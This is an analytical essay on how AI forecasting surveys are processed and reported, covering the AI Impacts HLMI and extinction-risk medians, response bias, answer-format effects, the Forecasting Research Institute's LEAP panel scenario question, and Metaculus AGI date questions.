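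Seven articles are a small sample, selected by a search engine's ranking, but the imbalance is still hard to explain by chance. If the writers of the six articles with one date had each picked it by coin toss, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be 1 in 64. They may have picked HLMI because it comes first in the abstract and sounds more like what people mean by human-level AI, rather than out of bias. Whatever the reason, those six articles left out the second, much later date.

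People who cite the date also tend to leave out how it was calculated. The year 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, and could be so even if no individual had given a date near it. Sarma and colleagues call it "a median estimate", which suggests that half of the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

### One date or two

To counter selective quotation, Adamczewski publishes one figure that covers both questions. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, repeating randomly chosen FAOL answers until the two questions have equal weight, and then takes the median as before. He expects a single headline number to spread whatever the organisers do. Publishing two numbers lets readers pick the one that suits their preconceptions.

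He answers objections to mixing questions by pointing out that the organisers already do it. They average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions and publish the result as one date. Anyone who refuses on principle to combine differently worded questions would have to report those two versions separately too.

The reply is a valid objection to a blanket rule, but the two cases differ. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions define the same event in the same words, so an average of the two at least refers to that event. The people asked about HLMI and FAOL may have pictured different events, in which case 2073 isn't a forecast of either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, notes that the FAOL date changes much more between rounds, and a pooled figure would have some of that instability.

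The pooled date also depends on how the two groups are weighted. More than half of the HLMI group puts the probability by 2073 above 50%, and more than half of the FAOL group puts it below 50%, so the pooled median falls between the two groups. Adamczewski weights them equally, which is a natural choice. Counting each respondent once would instead give HLMI 69% of the weight, because more people answered that question, and would move the date earlier.

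In its defence of the survey's methods, AI Impacts says that randomly assigning different wordings makes it possible to check how robust respondents' views are. For HLMI and FAOL, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Readers shown only 2073 would not learn this, whereas "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" is barely longer and gives them a fair idea of how much weight the date can carry. Adamczewski rates his confidence that pooling is an improvement as "moderate", and he wants the separate results to stay available. The evidence so far favours putting the separate results in the headline and the pooled one in a footnote.

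The peer-reviewed version by Grace and colleagues, who organised the survey, was published ten months after the reanalysis. It still fits gamma curves, averages them and reports HLMI and FAOL under separate headings.

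## The extinction-risk median: who answers, and on what scale

The most quoted number from the AI Impacts surveys is the probability AI researchers give to AI wiping out humanity. News sites reported it as 5% in January 2024, and it rose to 10% in the latest round. Each respondent types a percentage, and the published figure is the median, with no curve-fitting. This avoids most of the processing choices that affect the HLMI date, but the number still depends on which researchers reply and the format in which they have to answer.

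### Four versions of the question

In the 2023 survey, just under half of the respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The others received one of two variants at random, either the same question limited to the next 100 years or one about the same outcomes as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In a fourth question, everyone divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

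| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 5% |

Katja Grace concludes in her FAQ for AI Impacts that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar across all four versions, which is correct as a lower limit. But the first and third rows can't both be right. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable, yet the third row has the higher median. The survey assigned the versions at random, so a difference in opinion between the groups probably doesn't explain this, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Respondents may give a higher probability when the question names a cause because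 that makes the disaster easier to imagine.

The fourth question has the same median as the general question, but its mean was 9%, against 16.2%. Respondents had to make their five answers add up to 100%, so a higher probability for "extremely bad" meant a lower one for other outcomes, and this may have restrained them. The medians for the five outcomes don't have to add up to 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the 2016 round, a total of 80%.

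None of the four questions is about extinction alone, although the headlines usually were, such as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Grace lists the lack of a separate extinction question among the survey's real weaknesses. She included disempowerment because she was interested in any outcome amounting to the end of humanity, but she can't tell how much of the 5% was meant for literal extinction, and there is some evidence that it was a small part. Several respondents commented on other kinds of catastrophe.

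### Why the median doubled

Half of the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 said 5% or less, but a minority gave probabilities high enough to pull the mean up to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, puts the middle 90% of their answers between 0% and 70%. Some journalists confused the 5% median with the mean. IT Brew (2024) called it the "average estimate" and IFLScience called it the mean.

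Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question in the December 2024 round. The median doubled, while the mean rose by about an eighth, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, such as 5 or 10 rather than 7. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 answer below 5%, 21 answer 5% and 49 answer 10% or more. If two of the people at 5% switch to 10%, the median rises from 5% to 10%, while the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

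In both rounds, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was close to one half, the point at which the median moves from 5% to 10%. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents to the three extinction questions gave at least 10%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must belong to the question about losing control, the only one with a median of 10%. For the others, the share was below half, so the median was 5%.

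Concern probably grew between the two rounds, but by much less than a factor of two. Even the rise in the mean is only moderately good evidence of growth. If the answers in 2024 were as spread out as in 2023, and about half of the respondents again received the general question, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the observed rise of 2.1 points is about two standard errors.

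### Who replied

AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses in 2023, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or 10%. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where the organisers find names to invite.

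A response rate of 10% or 15% is not unusual. Grace cites Hamilton, who analyzed 199 surveys and found a median rate of 26%, but expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The rate matters less than whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than their colleagues.

Take 1,300 researchers, of whom 400 put the risk at 10% or more and 900 put it lower. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the organisers receive 60 worried answers and 90 others. They report that 40% of researchers are worried, when the true share is 31%. In general, if a share *s* of respondents is worried, and worried people are *r* times as likely to reply, the share among everyone invited is

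*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose 40% of respondents are worried. If worried researchers are 1.5 times as likely to reply as other researchers, the true share of worried researchers is 31%. If they are three times as likely to reply, it is 18%. If the other researchers are instead 1.5 times as likely to reply as the worried ones, the true share is 50%.

Applying a factor of 1.5 to the 2024 round reduces the share who gave at least 10% from 51% to 41%, and the median falls below 10% again. The 5% median from 2023 is more robust. If people who would answer below 5% reply less often by the same factor, the median stays at 5% or more as long as the respondent at the 40th percentile answered at least 5%. Grace reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%, which is close but doesn't establish that the 40th was too.

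Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended the survey in the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought worried researchers might be up to 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, but found two or three times implausible. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about a factor of 1.5, he said, and the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. The critic he was answering replied that medical journals such as *JAMA* and the *BMJ* expect response rates above 60%, and that at 15% nobody can rule out a serious bias. That's true, but Christiano at least offered a guess at the size of the bias.

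### The critics and Grace's defence

The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers invited to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the email, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior and get less email, and she criticises the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

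Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI applies only to the fourth question. The other three refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so respondents can answer them even if they think HLMI will never exist, yet their medians are at least as high. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. The only version that names a mechanism, losing control, also has the highest median, so responses do depend on how much detail the question gives about how the outcome would happen.

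Other critics object to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, at $50 each, to reduce non-response bias. The source of the funds is a fair reason to look closely at the questions, and critics can do so because the questions are public.

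Grace argues against a large bias, starting with what people knew when they decided whether to take part. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left because of the questions about risk.

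Some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. Grace's rough guess, from an informal poll with only twelve replies, is that this might explain at most 10% of non-responses. If 85% of those invited didn't reply, 10% of the non-respondents is 8.5% of the whole list. If all of that 8.5% would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for the whole list would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of respondents, which was 5%, the same as the reported median.

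Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the 5% can't have come from too many enthusiasts taking the survey.

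This rules out one kind of bias but makes the median somewhat less authoritative. The median is the same without anyone who has thought much about the subject, so it largely reflects the first reactions of people for whom the topic has, in the survey's words, "come up in conversation a few times". Christiano thinks this complicates the results far more than non-response does. Dietterich similarly complains that most respondents aren't performing a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't claim that they are, but argues that the answers refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and first reactions are good enough for that purpose.

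We also don't know whether the remaining bias exaggerates the risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace found that people who took their first degree in Asia, the group that expects HLMI earliest, were 84% as likely to reply as invitees in general. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate. Women replied at about two thirds of the general rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up about a tenth of those invited.

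### The same question put to others

Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a version of the general question to a very different group in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their respondents had come to hear Soares speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median among 89 people was 50%, and afterwards it was 70%.

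The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and most of them weren't academics. The question also differed, because it told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes regulation as a reason for optimism. People chose among seven ranges instead of typing a number. The lowest range was "under 5%". The median answer before the talk was the middle range, 40–60%, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". People who have no firm view often choose the middle of a scale, so part of the gap between 5% and 50% may come from the answer options. Kestin and Soares mention most of these differences and don't present their audience as typical.

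O'Donovan and co-authors asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. Grace criticises the survey for its 4% response rate and for not explaining how the organisers selected the people they invited. Even with a perfect sample, the result wouldn't contradict the 5% or the 10%, because somebody can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, more respondents also had substantial or extreme concern about AI-generated false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

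In November 2026, Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models' training data may include the question and the published answers to it, and 18% of the explanations they generated referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, so the results should not be treated as 241 new opinions that confirm the 2024 survey. Kauk considers it unlikely that the answers are independent judgements. More expensive models gave higher figures, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom, and he leaves open whether this is related to the models' capabilities.

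Estimates of extinction risk also differ between subject specialists and skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differ by roughly a factor of ten. Slower expected progress among superforecasters may not explain the gap, because in 2026 they expected faster progress than experts did on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The comparison is loose because these weren't the same people as in the tournament. Still, a panel's views on speed may tell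 us little about its views on danger, and a median for "experts" is hard to interpret without knowing who they are.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The choice of respondents can change the median by a factor of ten, and in one experiment a different answer format changed it by a factor of 750,000. People who gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the form instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. With a world population of eight billion, those medians correspond to 400 million and about 530 expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute published the result in 2023, and Bouchard (2025) recounts it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

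The 5% in this experiment came from different respondents than the AI researchers' 5% in the AI Impacts survey, and they were asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. In the FAQ, Grace calls them only "a group of respondents". She adds that nobody knows whether the effect would also appear in "highly quantitatively educated populations", which suggests that this group wasn't one. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with probabilities every day, but they aren't immune, since they gave a higher probability to losing control than to the wider event that includes it.

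The two forms differed in their scale and in whether they showed examples. On a percentage scale, every risk from one in a hundred down to one in a billion falls between 0 and 1, so anyone who answers in whole numbers has to choose 0 or 1. In the 1-in-X format, respondents can give a risk ten times smaller by adding a zero. The 1-in-X form also showed examples, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, which could have anchored the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test percentages with examples and 1-in-X without them.

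The experiment also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, as Grace points out. The low figure implies that the end of humanity by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, is 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example. Few people who have studied those dangers would put the probability that low.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the institute's report on its expert panel, replied to Bouchard that citing this experiment as evidence about framing conflates framing with an "elicitation/measurement/instrumentation issue in low-probability forecasting". He sees framing as mainly about how a question is phrased. He also said that forum posts by the institute's staff are not its official position, and that the panel includes its own tests for framing effects.

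Murphy's distinction predicts where the problem should occur. People have little feeling for the difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million, so their answers in that range will depend heavily on the form. They have a much better feeling for the difference between 30% and 60%. On this view, the experiment is no reason to distrust a forecast that AI will probably pass some test by 2030. We can't say the same of extinction forecasts, because people disagree about whether the probability of extinction is tiny.

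Grace gives several reasons for thinking that the researchers' 5% doesn't stand for a tiny probability. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would, if entering a whole number, type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a minuscule probability. These arguments are good, but a weaker one is that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher answers. Researchers who consider the danger negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so sceptics may have dropped out of that group.

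She also concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correctly says that this doesn't change the median and barely changes the mean. If half of all respondents had typed 1% and meant zero, the mean would fall by only half a percentage point.

So far, the evidence on the 1-in-X format comes from one experiment, which had different respondents and a different question from the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, so it could test how much its figure depends on the percentage scale by giving part of its next sample the 1-in-X format, half with examples and half without.

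## The LEAP panel: a question about votes reported as a probability

AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers for each round of its survey, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Each survey, or wave, has five or six forecasting questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first three waves that November. One of its headline results was that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose the word "rapid" in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress.

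### Who is on the panel

Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute looks for people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited authors and staff at well-known think tanks. For comparison, it asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, including the time taken to explain the forecasts in writing.

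Non-response bias is still possible. Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found no substantial difference, which is reassuring about the traits they recorded. But reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For instance, lab employees with time for monthly surveys may be less excited about their work than their colleagues.

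The Forecasting Research Institute also repeats some questions. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The comparison leaves out anyone who had stopped answering, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves alone.

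### A forecast of a vote

Most LEAP questions have a checkable outcome, such as a benchmark score, so the institute can grade the forecasts when the date arrives. There is no such measure of "rapid progress", so the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which of three scenarios best matches the state of AI, and to compare the 2025 forecasts with the votes.

This is *intersubjective resolution*, settling a question by what a panel later says rather than by an observed fact. Connacher Murphy used the term when defending the question in the discussion under Bouchard's post. In the report, he and his colleagues use it more narrowly, for methods that score people's forecasts against other participants' forecasts. They list the scenario question under "ground truth", presumably because somebody can count the votes.

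In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. In the rapid one, AI systems can surpass the best human workers, and a single agent can write a novel of prizewinning quality, adapt it into a film and negotiate the contracts for both. The item opens with the question, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match, and does not repeat the question in the roughly three and a half pages that follow.

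The experts' answers averaged 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues presented these averages in the main text as the chances of each scenario. They wrote in a footnote that they had asked for "the probability LEAP panelists will choose" each one, and in the executive summary that panelists had forecast what "the average LEAP panelist" would say. The actual question appeared only in the appendix. Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out its consequences in December 2025.

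### One belief, several answers

A panelist could have been estimating whether progress will be rapid, whether "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, or what share of the panel will choose it. In titotal's example, which reduces the choice to "rapid" or "not rapid", a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress has been rapid, and 20% of the time if it hasn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" should then be

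0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36.

She should answer 36%, although she believes the probability of rapid progress is 23%. She thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so the panel has far more chances to say "rapid" wrongly than to miss rapid progress. Even if she expected the panel to be wrong only 10% of the time, whether or not progress was rapid, she should answer 28%.

According to titotal, the two numbers agree only if the panelist expects the panel to be infallible. That is slightly too strong. If she believes progress will be rapid with probability *b*, and expects the panel to say "rapid" with probability *t* when that is true and *f* when it is false, her answer is

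*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

This equals *b* when the two kinds of error cancel out, that is, when *b*(1 − *t*) = (1 − *b*)*f*. With a belief of 23% and a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress, they cancel out if the panel wrongly says "rapid" in about 3% of the cases where progress is not rapid, but there is no particular reason to expect that error rate.

We can also work backwards from the published 23%. Someone who gave that answer under the 90% and 20% assumptions would put the probability of rapid progress at (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If they instead expected the panel to err 10% of the time in either direction, the probability would be about 16%.

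So far this concerns the panel's overall verdict, but the institute had asked for a share of the votes. titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 13 will choose it if not. The panelist still believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects either 49 or 13 votes for "rapid", but she has to enter a single number, and the best one depends on how the institute scores her error.

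| Her guess | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people (23% of the panel) | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21 people (37%) | 230 | 12.6 |
| 49 people (86%) | 998 | 27.7 |

Under squared error, the best guess is the weighted average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people. Under absolute error, it is the median outcome, 13 people. It is a coincidence that 13 out of 57 is also 23%. titotal gives 20 and 11 people, which would be right if the lower count were 11.

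The institute uses squared error, so she should enter the share of votes she expects "rapid" to receive, which is 37%. That share equals the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for "rapid". Her answer is therefore a probability, but it is about a panelist's opinion in 2030.

Bouchard illustrates the confusion with a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so she doesn't see how the answers could reveal anyone's probability of an eruption. They could if they were scored by squared error because, as with the Brier score, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely would do best to answer 51%. The expected vote share equals the probability of an eruption if the experts will be unanimous and right, which is reasonable to expect in this case.

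Forecasters with different expectations about the panel's votes can give the same answer. Someone who is certain that the panel will split 28–49–23 should enter 23% for "rapid", even though they give "rapid" no chance of being the most common answer. Someone who expects a unanimous panel, with a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid", should also enter 23%.

Few people will do these calculations during a survey. titotal thinks many panelists probably answered one of the simpler questions instead. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had thought the number was the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. He called his mistake "decent evidence that the question is too confusing to be useful" in the discussion under Bouchard's post. The institute also had to drop a question about AI in schools from the third wave because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

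The public's answers are also a little odd. Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the comparisons Murphy and colleagues made, but their average for "rapid" was higher, at 26% against 23%. This may be because people who lost track of the question drifted towards an even three-way split of 33% each. The averages alone can't confirm this.

### The institute's replies

The institute defends the indirect question partly by arguing that it can be scored. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario has happened, and then nobody could grade a direct forecast or reward the forecaster for accuracy. titotal accepts this as a reason to include some scorable questions, but would have preferred to learn what the experts believe on this one. In the same wave, the institute did ask directly for probabilities about the scale of AI's impact, and told panelists that it would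 not resolve that question because it was "inherently subjective".

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argues that a forecast of other people's views is useful in itself. In an exchange that titotal quotes, he imagines a stubborn expert called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's vote carries no information, but his forecast of what his peers will say might, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal replies that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random.

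This objection seems right to me if the aim is to find out what experts think about AI. Karger's method is fine for predicting the panel's vote, but a result obtained that way should be published as a prediction of a vote.

Karger also replies that the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism doesn't affect them much. titotal calls this a fair point and notes that the dispute is about one of 18 questions. The finding most closely connected to the 23% is that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. If the experts' real probability of rapid progress is lower than 23%, as it would be under the assumptions in titotal's example, the gap between the two groups is even larger.

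Readers who want the probability itself lose more. Titotal counts only two to five of the 18 questions as about AI progress in a broad sense, and the institute cited this question twice when it announced the report.

By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication, the institute had corrected its wording. The report now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. The institute made the same change to its forum announcement. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how many panelists had answered a different question.

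For future surveys, titotal suggests first asking for the probability of each scenario. The institute could then ask how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid. It could score the follow-up questions and use the first question to learn what people believe.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human help. The panelists had no milder option. If they took the slow scenario as the least that could plausibly happen, it may have anchored their answers and made the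 other two seem less far-fetched.

Bouchard cites other forecasts in a comment on titotal's post to argue that the floor is too high. The Metaculus median for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected general-purpose humanoid robots for chores in about a decade. The comparisons are loose because both forecasts are about more capable machines than the slow, supervised robot in the scenario. The programming part of the scenario looks less ambitious than it did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had measured an 80% success rate for one model on software tasks that take people about three hours.

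Murphy replied that panelists had to choose the scenario "best matching" reality, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and he thought they could understand this. He said the question wasn't meant to capture extreme outcomes and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. He also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues seem to have been closer to that view than to Bouchard's, since their executive summary describes the slow scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels".

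"Best matching" solves the logical problem because everyone has an option to choose. It doesn't rule out anchoring, which can affect even people who understand the question. Murphy also agreed that the report should have included the phrase wherever it gave the percentages.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, looked for signs of anchoring in the answers. He argued that if panelists had thought the slow scenario was a very high bar, they would have given it much more than 28%. Bouchard answered that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The AI Impacts survey supports her, because nobody could have discovered the gap between tasks and occupations from the answers about tasks alone. An anchor that made "slow" look like the minimum would also lower the percentage for "slow", so we might see 28% with or without one. Tereick also suggested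 checking whether the scenario answers conflict with those on other LEAP questions. That approach is more promising, but Bouchard found the questions hard to compare.

### The date for AGI

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked when AGI would arrive. It again relied on a future vote, but this time it explicitly asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

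The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description sets a higher standard of performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require the system to cover every occupation.

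The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading for this result refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That date leaves out the 20% chance that no such vote happens this century, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. Good Judgment similarly complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on the fifth wave lost the nuance of the full report.

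To include the missing 20%, we multiply each conditional probability by 0.8.

| By the end of | Probability if the vote happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

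This estimate is still rough, because it treats the medians of separate questions as if one person had given them all. Suppose that, of three experts, Ana gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2080. Ben gives 95% and 2050. Carla thinks AGI will come fairly soon or not for a very long time, so she gives 40% and 2040. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, so the calculation above would again give a date in the 2050s. But only Ben's overall probability reaches 50% that early. Ana's reaches 50% in the 2080s, and Carla's doesn't reach it this century. The median of their unconditional dates is therefore in the 2080s. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating an unconditional date for each panelist and then taking the median.

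Both 2050 and 2057 are later than the 2042 date for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey, although LEAP's target is easier in most respects. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP's AGI can cost five times as much as people. The mix of professions on the panel probably doesn't explain the gap. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the first three waves, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. The voting rule might explain some of the gap, because panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

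## Metaculus: what a community median date tracks

LEAP will settle its AGI question by a panel's vote, whereas the forecasting website Metaculus settles its two best-known AGI questions by tests set out in writing. On 26 October 2026, the median date on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI system" and 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system". For the second question, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

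### From 1,800 forecasters to one date

Users forecast a date by adjusting sliders to shape a probability curve over the coming years. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves and leave some probability for dates beyond the last year on the scale. Metaculus describes its Community Prediction as the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency. But for a date question, the software averages the curves using those weights, and the headline date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

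Forecasters have long quoted the weights as proportional to *e*^√*n*, where *n* counts standing forecasts from oldest to newest. If 1,800 forecasts are standing, the newest 100 carry about 70% of the weight and the newest 200 about 92%. The page shows "1.8k forecasters" next to the date, but under this formula the date mostly reflects the hundred or so people who forecast most recently.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts rather than their age, so a forecast made in spring still counts almost fully in autumn if few people have forecast since. On Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the number of forecasters rose by only 11 between 18 July and 31 August 2025, although earlier forecasters may also have revised their forecasts.

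Metaculus removes stale forecasts. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime, or three days for a question open for a month, unless the user reaffirms it. Anthony (2020) set *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to close in 2200, 180 years after it opened. A forecast entered in 2020 will therefore stand until 2038 unless the platform caps the period or users shorten it in their settings.

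### Four tests for each question

The weaker Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". Its four tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The stronger question's tests need only be passable by some humans, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on the prediction market Manifold.

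| | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Questions | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam collection and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
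| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy.

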